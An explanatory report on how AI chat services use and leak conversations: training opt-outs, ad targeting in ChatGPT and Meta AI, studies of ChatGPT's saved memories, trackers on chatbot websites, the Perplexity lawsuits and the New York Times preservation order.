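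The user has to rule out other ways the number could reach the model. Chat memory could supply it without any training, so she should run the test from a different account. She must also not have posted the sentence online. She should count every attempt, because if she tests 20 models, the chance that at least one ranks 417 first by luck is about 2%. Similarly, if 10,000 people ran the test on a model that had trained on none of their chats, about ten would still see their number ranked first, and they would be the most likely to post about it.

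In September 2026 an anonymous commenter on a technology forum reported planting hundreds of canary strings with all the big providers and getting "very few" hits. Without the lists the strings were drawn from, nobody can tell whether that is more than chance would produce.

To test an opt-out, the nurse would turn training off before typing the sentence. If 417 then ranked first, and she had not clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in that chat, she would have strong evidence that the provider had broken its promise.

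### Why canaries seldom work on a chat service

The nurse's sentence appears once among an enormous number of others. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), found that models generated a passage about 1,000 times as often when it occurred ten times in the training data as when it occurred once. For *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted trap sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could not detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times. Only longer traps, repeated far more often, reached a detection score of 0.75.

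The nurse could paste her sentence into hundreds of chats, but a provider that removed duplicates and limited each user's share, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would discard most of them. It might discard all of them, because a filter for personal details could flag a locker number as a door code, and a quality filter could remove an aimless chat about a clarinet. The provider might also use the chat only to rate replies, so the model would never train on the sentence.

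Ranking the 1,000 possible numbers by probability is also difficult, because a chat page returns text without the probabilities behind it. Developer interfaces that provide probabilities have typically covered only the few most likely next words. The nurse could instead ask the model to complete the sentence thousands of times and count the answers. Suppose the model starts out with no preference among the numbers, and training doubles the probability of 417 from 0.1% to 0.2%. In 10,000 completions, she would expect 417 about 20 times and any other number about 10 times. But the most frequent of the 999 other numbers would also appear about 20 times by chance, so she could easily miss a real effect. An ordinary subscription may also not allow 10,000 requests.

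She therefore learns almost nothing from a null result. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the provider did or did not train on her chat, and that the test would detect training 5% of the time if it had happened, which may be too high an estimate. The probability that the provider trained on the chat falls only from 50% to about 49% if 417 does not come first, but rises to about 98% if it does.

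### The switch that turned itself back on

Users can at least check the setting that is supposed to keep their chats out of training, and in September 2026 a number of them reported finding it on. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on an unsigned site that campaigns about harms from AI, describes a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News on 9 and 10 September. The person who started the discussion had turned off "Improve the model for everyone", noted when, and later found it on again. Another user, who had turned it off the week before, also found it on. A third found it on after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

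An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion that the company takes great care over privacy and does more than the law requires, but did not explain the reports that the switch turns itself back on. The same week, Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called a different complaint "flatly false". The developer Edoardo Contente had argued that offering two ways to opt out, in the app and through a form on OpenAI's privacy portal, made it look as if one might not be enough. OpenAI's help page confirms that either is sufficient.

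The reports come from people who chose to post, and nobody has published a check of their claims. Some may have misremembered their setting or looked at a different account. An update or a change of plan may have reset the setting to its default, which would fit the third report and explain why many users saw no change. The AI Downside found no evidence of intent. Even an unintended reset would let OpenAI train on whatever affected users typed until they noticed it.

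Inspecting browser data hasn't helped users tell so far. In a thread titled *Bug fix* on OpenAI's developer forum, users discussed a cookie value called "isOptedOut", which looks like a record of the training choice. One user examined the code and concluded that the value seems to control whether the cookie stores account details, with no visible connection to training.

OpenAI could settle the question with a log showing when each affected account's setting changed and whether the cause was a click, an app update, a new subscription or a change on the company's side. Users could request their own entries under data protection law, if OpenAI keeps such a log and treats it as personal data. Outsiders could also open a few hundred accounts, turn the setting off in all of them, put a random half through an update or a change of plan, and photograph the setting every week. If such events reset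 one account in 50, a group of 100 would have about an 87% chance of at least one reset.

Some organisations already keep public records of policy wording. ConductAtlas' *User Control Over Model Training Opt-Out* preserves the sentence in which OpenAI promised in March 2026 that users "can easily choose" whether their content trains its models, so anyone can see if the wording changes. No such public record exists for the training switch in a user's own account, so people who want one have to take dated screenshots. They can also file an opt-out request through the portal as a second safeguard. If OpenAI honours each opt-out independently, as Sottiaux said, the request should hold even when the switch in the app does not.

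## How chats are used to build profiles and target advertising

Even if a user turns off training, a provider can still store facts about them to shape later answers and match their conversations to advertisements. OpenAI does both, and Meta uses chats with its assistant to choose advertisements and posts. Both companies have announced these uses, so outsiders mainly need to check what goes into the profile, who receives it and whether the companies keep to the limits they promised.

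### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October, reports that the programme reaches 89 countries and has had more than 100,000 advertisers.

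The ads appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan. OpenAI doesn't show them in temporary chats, on its other plans, or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. Free users can turn off ads, but then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI's software has to process the conversation to choose an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the software turns the chat into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It uses these to find ads that might fit, and a language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant, but OpenAI does not treat these hints as exact keywords. If several ads qualify, it weighs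 each ad's relevance against the advertiser's bid.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, every ad can draw on the current chat and on basic context such as the user's general location and language. With personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, memories, and which ads the user clicked or hid. Users can exclude past chats and memories with a separate switch. The page does not state whether personalisation is on by default, but its picture of the settings shows both switches on, and its instructions explain how to turn them off.

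European users have stronger formal protection. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company needs consent to personalise ads. People who refuse still get ads based on the current chat, their location, the time of day and their type of device. In October, OpenAI still listed personalised ads as initially unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

Suppose the night nurse had asked about her lithium on the Free plan. OpenAI promises not to place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so she should see none beside that question. To keep this promise, the system must recognise that her chat is about health. The promise covers only where ads appear. If ChatGPT saved a memory that she takes lithium and she asked about curtains a week later, OpenAI would not tell the curtain seller about the drug, but its help page has no rule against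 using that memory to choose the ad she sees in the curtain chat.

Keeping ads away from minors also requires profiling. Where it can, OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as how long they have had their account, when they use it and the general topics they discuss.

### What advertisers receive and what they send back

OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only combined figures, such as total views and clicks, and never get chats, memories, names, email addresses, IP addresses or precise locations. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported in November that advertisers also cannot see the queries that triggered their ads, because OpenAI's own system writes those queries. These limits protect users, but they also prevent a worried advertiser from finding out whether its ads were shown to people because of their conversations about illness.

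Clicking an ad reveals more, because the user's browser opens the advertiser's website, which receives the user's IP address as any website does. If the advertiser aimed the ad at conversations about shift work, it can also guess what the visitor was discussing. Both can happen without OpenAI breaking its promise. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people chat with an advertiser's own agent after clicking. Under OpenAI's rule for messages to advertisers, the advertiser sees only what the user sends it directly.

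Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains to advertisers how the company works out whether an ad led to a purchase. OpenAI adds a code to the address of the page that opens when someone clicks the ad. A small program on the advertiser's site, the OpenAI Pixel, stores the code in a cookie and sends it back to OpenAI when the visitor buys something or fills in a form.

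If the code is missing, the pixel can use contact details that the visitor types into a form. In the browser, it converts them into a hash, a string of characters from which nobody can directly compute the original, and sends OpenAI the hash instead of the details themselves. But the same email address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI could hash its own users' addresses and look for a match. The feature exists to connect purchases to ads in this way. OpenAI made it the default for new website pixels and scheduled the same change for existing ones from 17 August 2026, though advertisers can opt out.

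ChatGPT users may not expect a shop they visit days later to report to OpenAI. OpenAI tells advertisers to inform their visitors and obtain any consent the law requires, so whether users are told depends on each shop.

OpenAI's statements about how it uses this information have also varied. In June 2026, it told developers it did not currently use data from its Conversions API, a server-to-server route for the same reports, to personalise ads for individuals. Its Europe policy of 24 August covers the use of information from advertisers "to serve more relevant ads" to people who consent. The policy may refer to other data, or OpenAI may be reserving a right it has not yet used.

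### Meta's use of AI chats

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, reels and ads they see (Meta, 2025, *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*). More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots.

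The change applied in "most regions". Meta did not name the exceptions, but press reports at the time listed the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta's announcement offered no way to exclude AI chats, and instead pointed users to Ads Preferences and feed controls, which change what they see. If someone has not added WhatsApp to Meta's Accounts Center, the company does not use their WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI to personalise their other accounts.

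Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This promise about ads is clearer than OpenAI's because it covers how Meta uses a topic as well as where the ad appears. But the new practice also covers recommended posts and groups, and Meta did not extend the exclusion to them. Meta also decides which conversations count as being about these topics. A question about lithium is plainly about health, but Meta might treat a question about sleeping after a night shift as interest in buying curtains.

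Meta can also learn about people from other users' chats. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, from Open Terms Archive's project tracking changes in companies' terms, found that the revised policy covers prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback. It also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages and content the user shared with them. Someone who never opens Meta AI can therefore appear in its data if a friend pastes in their message.

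### Memory as a profile

ChatGPT's memory may influence the ads a user sees, but its main purpose is to personalise answers. The model uses an internal tool called "bio" to save details worth keeping as short notes, such as "User likes Nirvana", which it can use in later conversations. Users can read, change or delete these notes.

ChatGPT can also refer to past chats directly. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a background process called Dreaming, which combines information from many conversations into one memory state. This makes it harder for users to trace the source of what the service has stored about them.

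Deleting one of these records does not necessarily delete the others. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a saved memory as separate controls, so someone who wants a fact removed should delete both. Ad settings contain a separate list of the ads the user has seen and the topics OpenAI uses to choose them. Users can clear this list, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase the data. Clearing it does not delete the chats, so if personalisation stays on, the system could derive similar topics from them again.

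In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using data exports donated by 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data. The exports contained conversations with times and model names, links to shared chats, and ratings of answers. The team searched the conversation file for the message that the memory tool returns after an update, and traced each one back to the saved note and the user's message before it. This gave them 2,050 memories from 65 people.

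Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT saved the others without being asked. OpenAI's documentation warns that ChatGPT may do this with useful details, but says it should not save sensitive information, such as health, religion or race, unless the user asks.

Dash and colleagues found that this second rule often failed. They had GPT-4o label the memories, and it placed 7%, or about 140, in the GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion. Even if all 84 memories that users had requested were in these categories, more than 50 sensitive memories would have been saved without a request. About 35% of participants had health information in memory. These numbers are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time on which memories contained personal data.

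About half of the notes recorded something about the person's mind, most often a wish or goal. One described a fear of failure in career decisions. GPT-4o compared the notes with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from the user's words and 14% as reasonable inferences. The rest had weak or no support, although some of those came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen. The note about Nirvana came from a request for similar bands.

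A larger study confirmed that users rarely ask for memories to be saved. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed exports that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. Of these users, 766 had a total of 7,051 saved memories. The researchers searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for spelling mistakes so that they would miss fewer. They found that users had asked for 4.64% of the memories, almost the same share as in the smaller study.

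Their claims about health need more caution. They report that the language model Llama 3.3 labelled 41% of memories as containing health information. But most of these mentioned only an age, a gender or a job, and the model rated more than half of them "no risk", its lowest score. Their figures also do not support their argument that memory disproportionately keeps the most dangerous details. High-risk entries made up 3.63% of memories and 3.62% of conversations. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or addiction, made up a smaller share of the health-related memories than of the health-related chats.

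The 256 high-risk memories still matter because ChatGPT can use a saved memory in any later conversation, whereas a remark in an old chat may never come up again. Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that the "memory updated" notice did not always appear when ChatGPT saved something.

Both studies describe the older system, in which each memory left a trace beside the message that prompted it. A background process that combines many chats may leave no such trace. Users can still search their own exports for the memory tool's entries, but finding none would not prove that OpenAI had drawn no conclusions about them.

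An easy precaution is to phrase requests so that they don't describe the person asking. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite requests this way, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten requests avoided tying sensitive information to the user. The nurse could likewise ask about the law on moving an employee who takes lithium, without mentioning that she is the employee.

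### Testing for a profile with an invented person

An outsider can also test a service without an export by inventing a person, letting the service learn about them, and checking whether later answers fit that person. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (USENIX Security, 2025), Yash Vekaria and colleagues did this with ten popular AI browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about the page a user has open. Several of the assistants inferred traits such as age, gender, income and interests, and used them to personalise answers in other contexts.

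To run a similar test on a chatbot, a tester could open ten new accounts and choose five at random. She chats about beekeeping in those five for several days, and about other topics in the rest for just as long. She then starts a new conversation in every account and asks for ideas for a weekend away. A friend who doesn't know which accounts discussed beekeeping reads the ten answers and picks the five that seem written for a beekeeper. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten, so if the service carried nothing over, the friend would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five.

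The final question must contain no hint of bees, and the tester must not have mentioned them in the other five accounts. She should also give each account its own browser and internet connection, since a service might otherwise link the accounts. Asking the chatbot what it knows about her would be a poorer test, because it might invent the answer.

The same design can test OpenAI's claim that when a user turns off ad personalisation, it does not use other chats, past ads or topics to choose ads. The tester could chat about bees on all ten accounts, turn personalisation off in a random five, and then ask the same unrelated question from every account. If the five accounts with personalisation off saw ads for hive tools as often as the others, and much more often than new accounts did, the setting would not be working as promised. This test would need many more accounts than the first, because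 ads depend on auctions and an advertiser might be reaching everyone in town at the time.

A positive result is strong evidence that the service uses a profile, although it does not show whether the information came from saved memories, past chats or something else. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the service has no profile, because the provider may use one only for advertising, abuse detection or estimating age, none of which need affect the answer to a question about weekends. The provider may also use the profile only after more chats than the tester had time for.

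### What "we never sell your data" leaves open

OpenAI says it never sells user data to advertisers. The practices described above are consistent with that promise. Advertisers pay to appear beside suitable conversations, and OpenAI can analyse chats, keep a list of topics and match ads to them without giving advertisers any record.

California's privacy law defines a sale as a transfer of personal information to a third party for money or something else of value. It separately defines "sharing" as disclosing personal information for advertising based on people's activity across different companies' sites and services. OpenAI's March 2026 policy for users outside the United States, which ConductAtlas (2026) preserved, ruled out both. The US policy of 18 May also rules out selling, but states that OpenAI may share "limited data" with marketing partners. PPC Land, a trade publication, noted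 that the policy calls this "targeted advertising".

This sharing is separate from the ads inside ChatGPT. OpenAI says it shares some information to promote its own products on other companies' sites and apps. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* reports that the data can include device IDs for people who do not opt out. OpenAI has dropped its promise not to share data, but its policy still does not permit sales, as EMARKETER acknowledges, so the article goes too far in calling the change a departure from the earlier promise never to sell. Data can also leave through advertising trackers on the chat page.

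A harder claim to assess is OpenAI's statement in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". Both studies of exports found health details in ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI could answer that saved memories often repeat what the user said rather than infer it, or that their purpose is to improve answers. To judge either defence, a regulator would need to see how the company uses the memories, including whether it uses them to choose ads.

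Users can turn off the sharing for OpenAI's own marketing in their account settings or, if they don't have an account, through the privacy link on the website. They can also set their browser to send Global Privacy Control, a signal that asks websites not to sell or share their data. OpenAI says it accepts this signal as an opt-out.

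## What trackers on chatbot websites send to other companies

The code on a chat page runs in the user's browser, so anyone with the right tools can record what it sends and to whom. Website owners add third-party trackers to count visitors, study how they use the site or find out which advertisements brought them there. In 2026, three research groups recorded this traffic on chatbot websites, and a user of Perplexity, a search engine that answers in chat form, sued the company over its trackers.

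### One prompt on 20 chatbots

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues ran tests on 20 popular chatbots at the University of California, Davis, for *Tracking Conversations* (2026). They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded everything the page sent until the answer was complete. The prompt combines a health matter with a hint about location. They used Chrome, which lacked the tracking protection built into Safari and Firefox. They repeated the test in private mode on the seven services that had one.

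They then searched the recordings for content and identity data. Content meant the prompt, its keywords, parts of the answer, the title the service gave the chat, and the chat's web address or identifier. Identity data meant the test account's name, email address, internal ID and cookies. Websites often compress or encode such data before sending it, so the team decompressed and decoded it first. They also looked for hashed versions, which they could compute because they knew the account's details.

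Seventeen of the 20 chatbots contacted at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, an anonymising service from the search company DuckDuckGo. Gemini sent page titles to Google Analytics, but the team did not count this as third-party contact because Google owns both. SeaArt, an image and role-play service, contacted 13 advertising companies in one session.

Fifteen chatbots sent chat addresses or identifiers to outside companies. That total appears to include Gemini, so a strict count would be 14. Three services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how people use a page.

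### How a chat leaves the page

Clarity is a session-replay tool, which records what a page displays so that the site's owner can replay a visit later. A shop can use it to see where customers hesitate, but on a chat page the recording includes the conversation. From ChatOn, Clarity received the question about pregnancy tests and a reply suggesting pharmacies such as CVS and Walgreens. It also received the account holder's name and email address, because the page displayed them.

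Page titles can also reveal what a chat is about. Many services name a chat after its first message and show the name in the browser tab. Analytics code collects the tab's title by default, since on most websites it is something like "Men's running shoes". Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, put the prompt in the title, and the title reached Google's advertising service DoubleClick. If the night nurse's chat had the title "Lithium and shift changes", a tracker could send another company most of what she wanted to keep private without collecting the chat itself.

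Each chat usually has its own web address, which trackers also collect by default. The address may reveal nothing about the conversation, but on some services anyone who has it can open the chat. LeakyLM, a project of the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in spring 2026. The researchers found that Grok's chats were open by default to anyone with the link, and that Grok sent those links to Google, and also to Meta and TikTok if the user accepted optional cookies. In a reply also titled *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argues that the researchers overstated the danger, because a leaked link could expose a conversation only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. On ChatGPT and Claude, only the account holder can open a chat's link unless they share the chat.

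The Davis team found that Perplexity sent a hash of the user's email address to Singular, a company that measures advertising. The hash identifies the person rather than the conversation, so Singular could recognise the user on any other site that sent it the same hash.

The team also compared these flows with the providers' privacy policies. Eight of the 20 policies described recipients only by category or purpose. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but not Clarity, which was receiving their users' conversations. Anthropic and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, listed a broad set of the third parties on their sites.

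### Leaks that appear after the first prompt

The Davis test stopped after one answer. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) started two chats on each of 42 chat services between 6 and 20 May and moved between them. They found that 21 services sent chat titles to trackers and that nine sent the user's exact words.

They then examined nine of the leaking services in a browser that logs every step a page's code takes. On three of these, the leak appeared only when the tester went back to an earlier chat. The service writes a chat's title after the first prompt, sometimes after the trackers have already run. Returning to the chat counts as a new page view, so the trackers run again and collect the finished title. Someone who tested only one prompt could miss the leak.

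The sample also included 17 specialist services for health, law and education. Some health chatbots passed on the exact words of a message about anxiety and sleeplessness. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent the chat's title and the user's email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Altogether, 15 services sent both the conversation and the email address to the same company. For eight of these, the company could link the two directly because they arrived in one request or with a shared identifier. For the other seven, it would have had to match them by IP address or browser characteristics.

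Several providers said in their policies that they did not sell data or share it for targeted advertising, even though advertising trackers on their sites were collecting chat titles. Bekos and colleagues think companies may have installed standard tracking tools without considering what a page title contains on a chat site. This fits TheLawGPT's response, which was to fix the leak by changing a tracker's configuration after the researchers reported it. OpenAI and xAI had already removed the trackers that collected titles from ChatGPT and Grok, so measurements like these can go out of date within weeks.

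### Doe v. Perplexity

On 31 March 2026, a Utah man filed a proposed class action under the name John Doe against Perplexity, Meta and Google in federal court in San Francisco, accusing Perplexity of leaking chats on purpose. He had asked Perplexity about social security, retirement savings and taxes, and believed those chats were private.

PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly* reports Doe's allegation that Perplexity's page loaded Meta's and Google's tracking code before a visitor typed anything. The code allegedly passed on users' opening prompts, the suggested follow-up questions they clicked, their email addresses and their chat URLs. He said that for people without a subscription, the URL contained the opening prompt and let outsiders read the whole conversation. He also alleged that Perplexity received advertising and analytics benefits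 in return.

Doe alleged that all this continued in Incognito mode, which he called a "sham". *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) reports that Doe quoted a notice telling Incognito users that their chats would not be saved to their history and would expire after 24 hours. This promise concerns retention, so Perplexity could have kept it while still sending prompts to other companies. The Davis team noticed a similar gap in chatbots' private-mode notices, which cover retention, training and personalisation but not tracking.

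Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer said the company had not been served with any lawsuit matching that description and so could not verify its existence or claims (Claims Journal, 2026). Meta pointed to its rule that advertisers must not send it sensitive information. Google said each business is responsible for controlling what it collects and telling its users. In these statements, none of the companies said whether the chats reached Meta and Google.

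The court never examined the allegations. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports that the judge refused to let Doe stay anonymous, so the case became Noel v. Perplexity. David Noel withdrew it on 1 May, before any defendant had answered the complaint. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", so he can file the case again. In June, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was still looking for Perplexity account holders to bring individual claims in private arbitration (*Did Perplexity AI share your private conversations with third parties?*, 2026).

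Batt points out that the legal claims depended mainly on consent. A company that clearly asked users for permission to share their chats, and got it, could defeat all the claims.

### Why the clean test does not settle the lawsuit

The Davis team found that private modes greatly reduced tracking. Only five of the seven services contacted third parties in private chats, and none sent them any content or user identity. That includes Perplexity, whose Incognito mode Noel had called a sham a few weeks earlier. The table compares his allegations with the three research groups' findings on Perplexity's website.

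| Source | Status | Period | Ordinary chats | Incognito chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noel's complaint | allegation, untested in court | before the filing on 31 March 2026 | prompts, chat addresses and emails to Meta and Google | the same |
| LeakyLM | finding | spring 2026 | chat addresses to Meta until 3 April; chat addresses and emails to Datadog, a monitoring service; hashed emails to Singular | described as affected, but without separate results |
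| Jazlan and colleagues | finding | April 2026 | hashed email and a visitor cookie to Singular; no content | no content or identity |
| Bekos and colleagues | finding | 6 to 20 May 2026 | no titles or prompts to trackers | not tested |

The dates alone could explain the difference between the Davis result and the complaint. According to Redwood City Pulse, Noel's proposed nationwide class covered chats between 7 December 2022 and 4 February 2026. LeakyLM reports that Perplexity stopped using the Meta Pixel, Meta's tracker for websites, on 3 April, three days after Noel sued. The Davis paper does not date its recordings, but it cites web pages that the team opened in the last week of April. If the recordings date from then, Perplexity had already removed the tracker when the team tested the site.

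The team also recorded only one private session per service, and websites often test changes on a fraction of their visitors. If Perplexity had loaded a tracker in one Incognito session out of ten, a single session would have had a 90% chance of missing it. A tester would need 29 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The team began recording only when it switched on the private mode, so the Davis result does not cover data that the ordinary page had already sent. If a user opens Perplexity normally and then turns on Incognito, the ordinary page may already have sent a tracker a hashed email address.

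Noel alleged that Perplexity also used Meta's Conversions API, through which a company's server reports events directly to Meta's server, so those transfers would never appear in a user's browser. His complaint covered Perplexity's mobile app as well, whereas the Davis team tested only websites.

The complaint does not undermine the Davis result either, because it concerns an earlier period and no court has tested its claims. LeakyLM supports one part of the complaint. Before 3 April, Perplexity sent chat addresses to Meta, and anyone with the address of a guest's chat could open it. Meta could therefore have read some conversations, but the researchers say they have no evidence that any tracker did. They also did not show that Perplexity sent Meta complete transcripts.

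For ordinary chats, LeakyLM's findings are harder to reconcile with the Davis team's. LeakyLM reported that Perplexity always sent Datadog the chat's address, which included roughly the first 30 characters of the opening question. The Davis team searched for keywords from its prompt and found no content leaving Perplexity. Perplexity may have changed its site between the tests, or the sessions may have differed in location or account type.

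Perplexity's old page code and server logs, together with Meta's and Google's records of the data they received, could show what happened before April. Noel might have obtained these through the court, but he withdrew the case before it reached that stage.

### Transfers that a browser recording misses

Researchers can sometimes find signs of server-to-server transfers without seeing the transfers themselves. LeakyLM reports that Claude's website contained settings for forwarding events from Anthropic's servers to 11 advertising and analytics services, including Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok. The settings for Meta's tracker let through the user's email address and country but blocked the chat's title. Only Anthropic or the recipients could confirm what Anthropic's servers actually sent.

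A provider can also route tracking data through its own web address. Microsoft's Copilot sends Clarity data to an address on Copilot's own site. The Davis team found message identifiers and the order of messages in that data, but no readable conversation text. ChatGPT sent data to an address at chatgpt.com, and that data included fields used by Datadog and Statsig, a company that helps websites run experiments. The researchers could not see whether OpenAI passed it on. An ad blocker that works from a list of outside addresses would not block it.

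Searching the traffic also finds data only in forms the tester anticipates. The Davis team looked for common encodings and hashes, so the test would have missed a page that encrypted the prompt with its own key before sending it to a tracker. Finding a match is much stronger evidence than finding none, because the recording contains both the data and the address that received it. But a match doesn't show whether the recipient stored the data or used it for advertising.

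How much users can reduce these flows depends on the service. According to LeakyLM, rejecting optional cookies on Claude stopped the Meta Pixel and the forwarding to the 11 services. Intercom, which supplies the site's customer-support window, still received the chat's URL and the user's email address, even if the user never opened that window. On Grok, Google Analytics ran regardless of the user's cookie choice. A browser that blocks trackers stops many of the remaining requests, but it cannot stop transfers between servers.

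### The lawsuit over the Comet browser

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. On 27 November 2026 two Californians, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, filed another proposed class action, this time over what Comet sends to Perplexity itself. The case depends on whether the Browsing History Access setting works, according to *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026, Engadget). The "privacy lapse" in the headline is still only an allegation.

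According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), Libiran and Martin say in their complaint that they turned the setting off and never opened the assistant while browsing. They allege that Comet still sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, along with identifiers for the device and the visitor. A page's address can include the words someone typed into a search engine. Libiran says he used Comet for online banking and to research medical symptoms, and Martin says she used it to research child custody proceedings.

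The plaintiffs also allege that one of Comet's built-in extensions monitors the active tab and passes each new address to another extension, which sends it to Perplexity. They say the sending stops in a tab only when the user starts a conversation with the assistant there. They suggest that Perplexity uses the address to prepare prompts such as "Summarize this article", but argue that this cannot justify sending it while the assistant's panel is closed.

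According to the complaint, Perplexity tells users beneath the setting that their browsing data stays on their device by default. It also says that Comet sends data to Perplexity "only when necessary to complete your request". If the plaintiffs are right about the transfers, the second statement would be hard to defend, since the plaintiffs had made no request to the assistant. The court filing that Bot Mutiny reviewed contains no response from Perplexity and no independent test results.

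An outsider could check this allegation more easily than most claims about AI chats. A tester could turn the setting off, leave the assistant closed and visit a page on her own website whose address contains a random string. She would record the computer's traffic with a proxy, a program that can decrypt and log it, and search for the string in requests to Perplexity's own addresses, including perplexity.ai, which a search limited to third parties would skip. She would then repeat the test with the setting on. If the string appeared only in the second test, the setting would be working in that version. The complaint does not identify the versions it describes, and Perplexity updates the extensions automatically, so even if a test in December found the setting working, it would not show what Comet sent when Libiran installed it in February.

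## What courts and regulators have learned about stored chats

David Noel dropped his case against Perplexity before any company had to hand over records. The New York Times's case against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft has gone much further. The newspaper sued in December 2023, accusing the companies of copying millions of articles to train their models, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers needed to see users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, so the copyright dispute turned into a long argument over how OpenAI stores chats. At the federal court in Manhattan, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises the exchange of evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her rulings.

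### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times and its co-plaintiffs, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), describe the dispute in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI. In January 2025 they asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. OpenAI answered that it could not pick out only the conversations that referred to their articles. On 13 May Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. She noted that OpenAI still had not told her whether it had taken any steps to preserve the data, or whether it could.

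OpenAI's chief operating officer explained the order to users in June (Lightcap, 2025, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI said it never stored. Lightcap promised that OpenAI would store the held chats separately, let only a small, audited legal and security team open them, and use them only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI objected to the order, but Stein upheld it, noting that the company's terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

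The two sides later agreed to end the preservation duty, and Wang signed the agreement on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts associated with almost 90 web domains listed by the publishers, most of them little-known news sites.

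If a user in Ohio and another in Dublin each deleted a chat in June 2025, both chats should have left OpenAI's systems by July. In late October, OpenAI was still holding the Ohio chat but no longer had to hold the Dublin one. It described the data it still held as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". That data probably goes back to April because chats deleted in the 30 days before the order had not yet been erased.

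The agreement also implies that OpenAI could still connect chats to a location and an account. Otherwise, it could not have exempted Europeans or searched for accounts tied to particular domains.

### Twenty million conversations

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI drew these at random, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and left out business, education and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats.

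OpenAI used software to find and mask personal details in the conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco estimated that processing 20 million conversations this way would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it.

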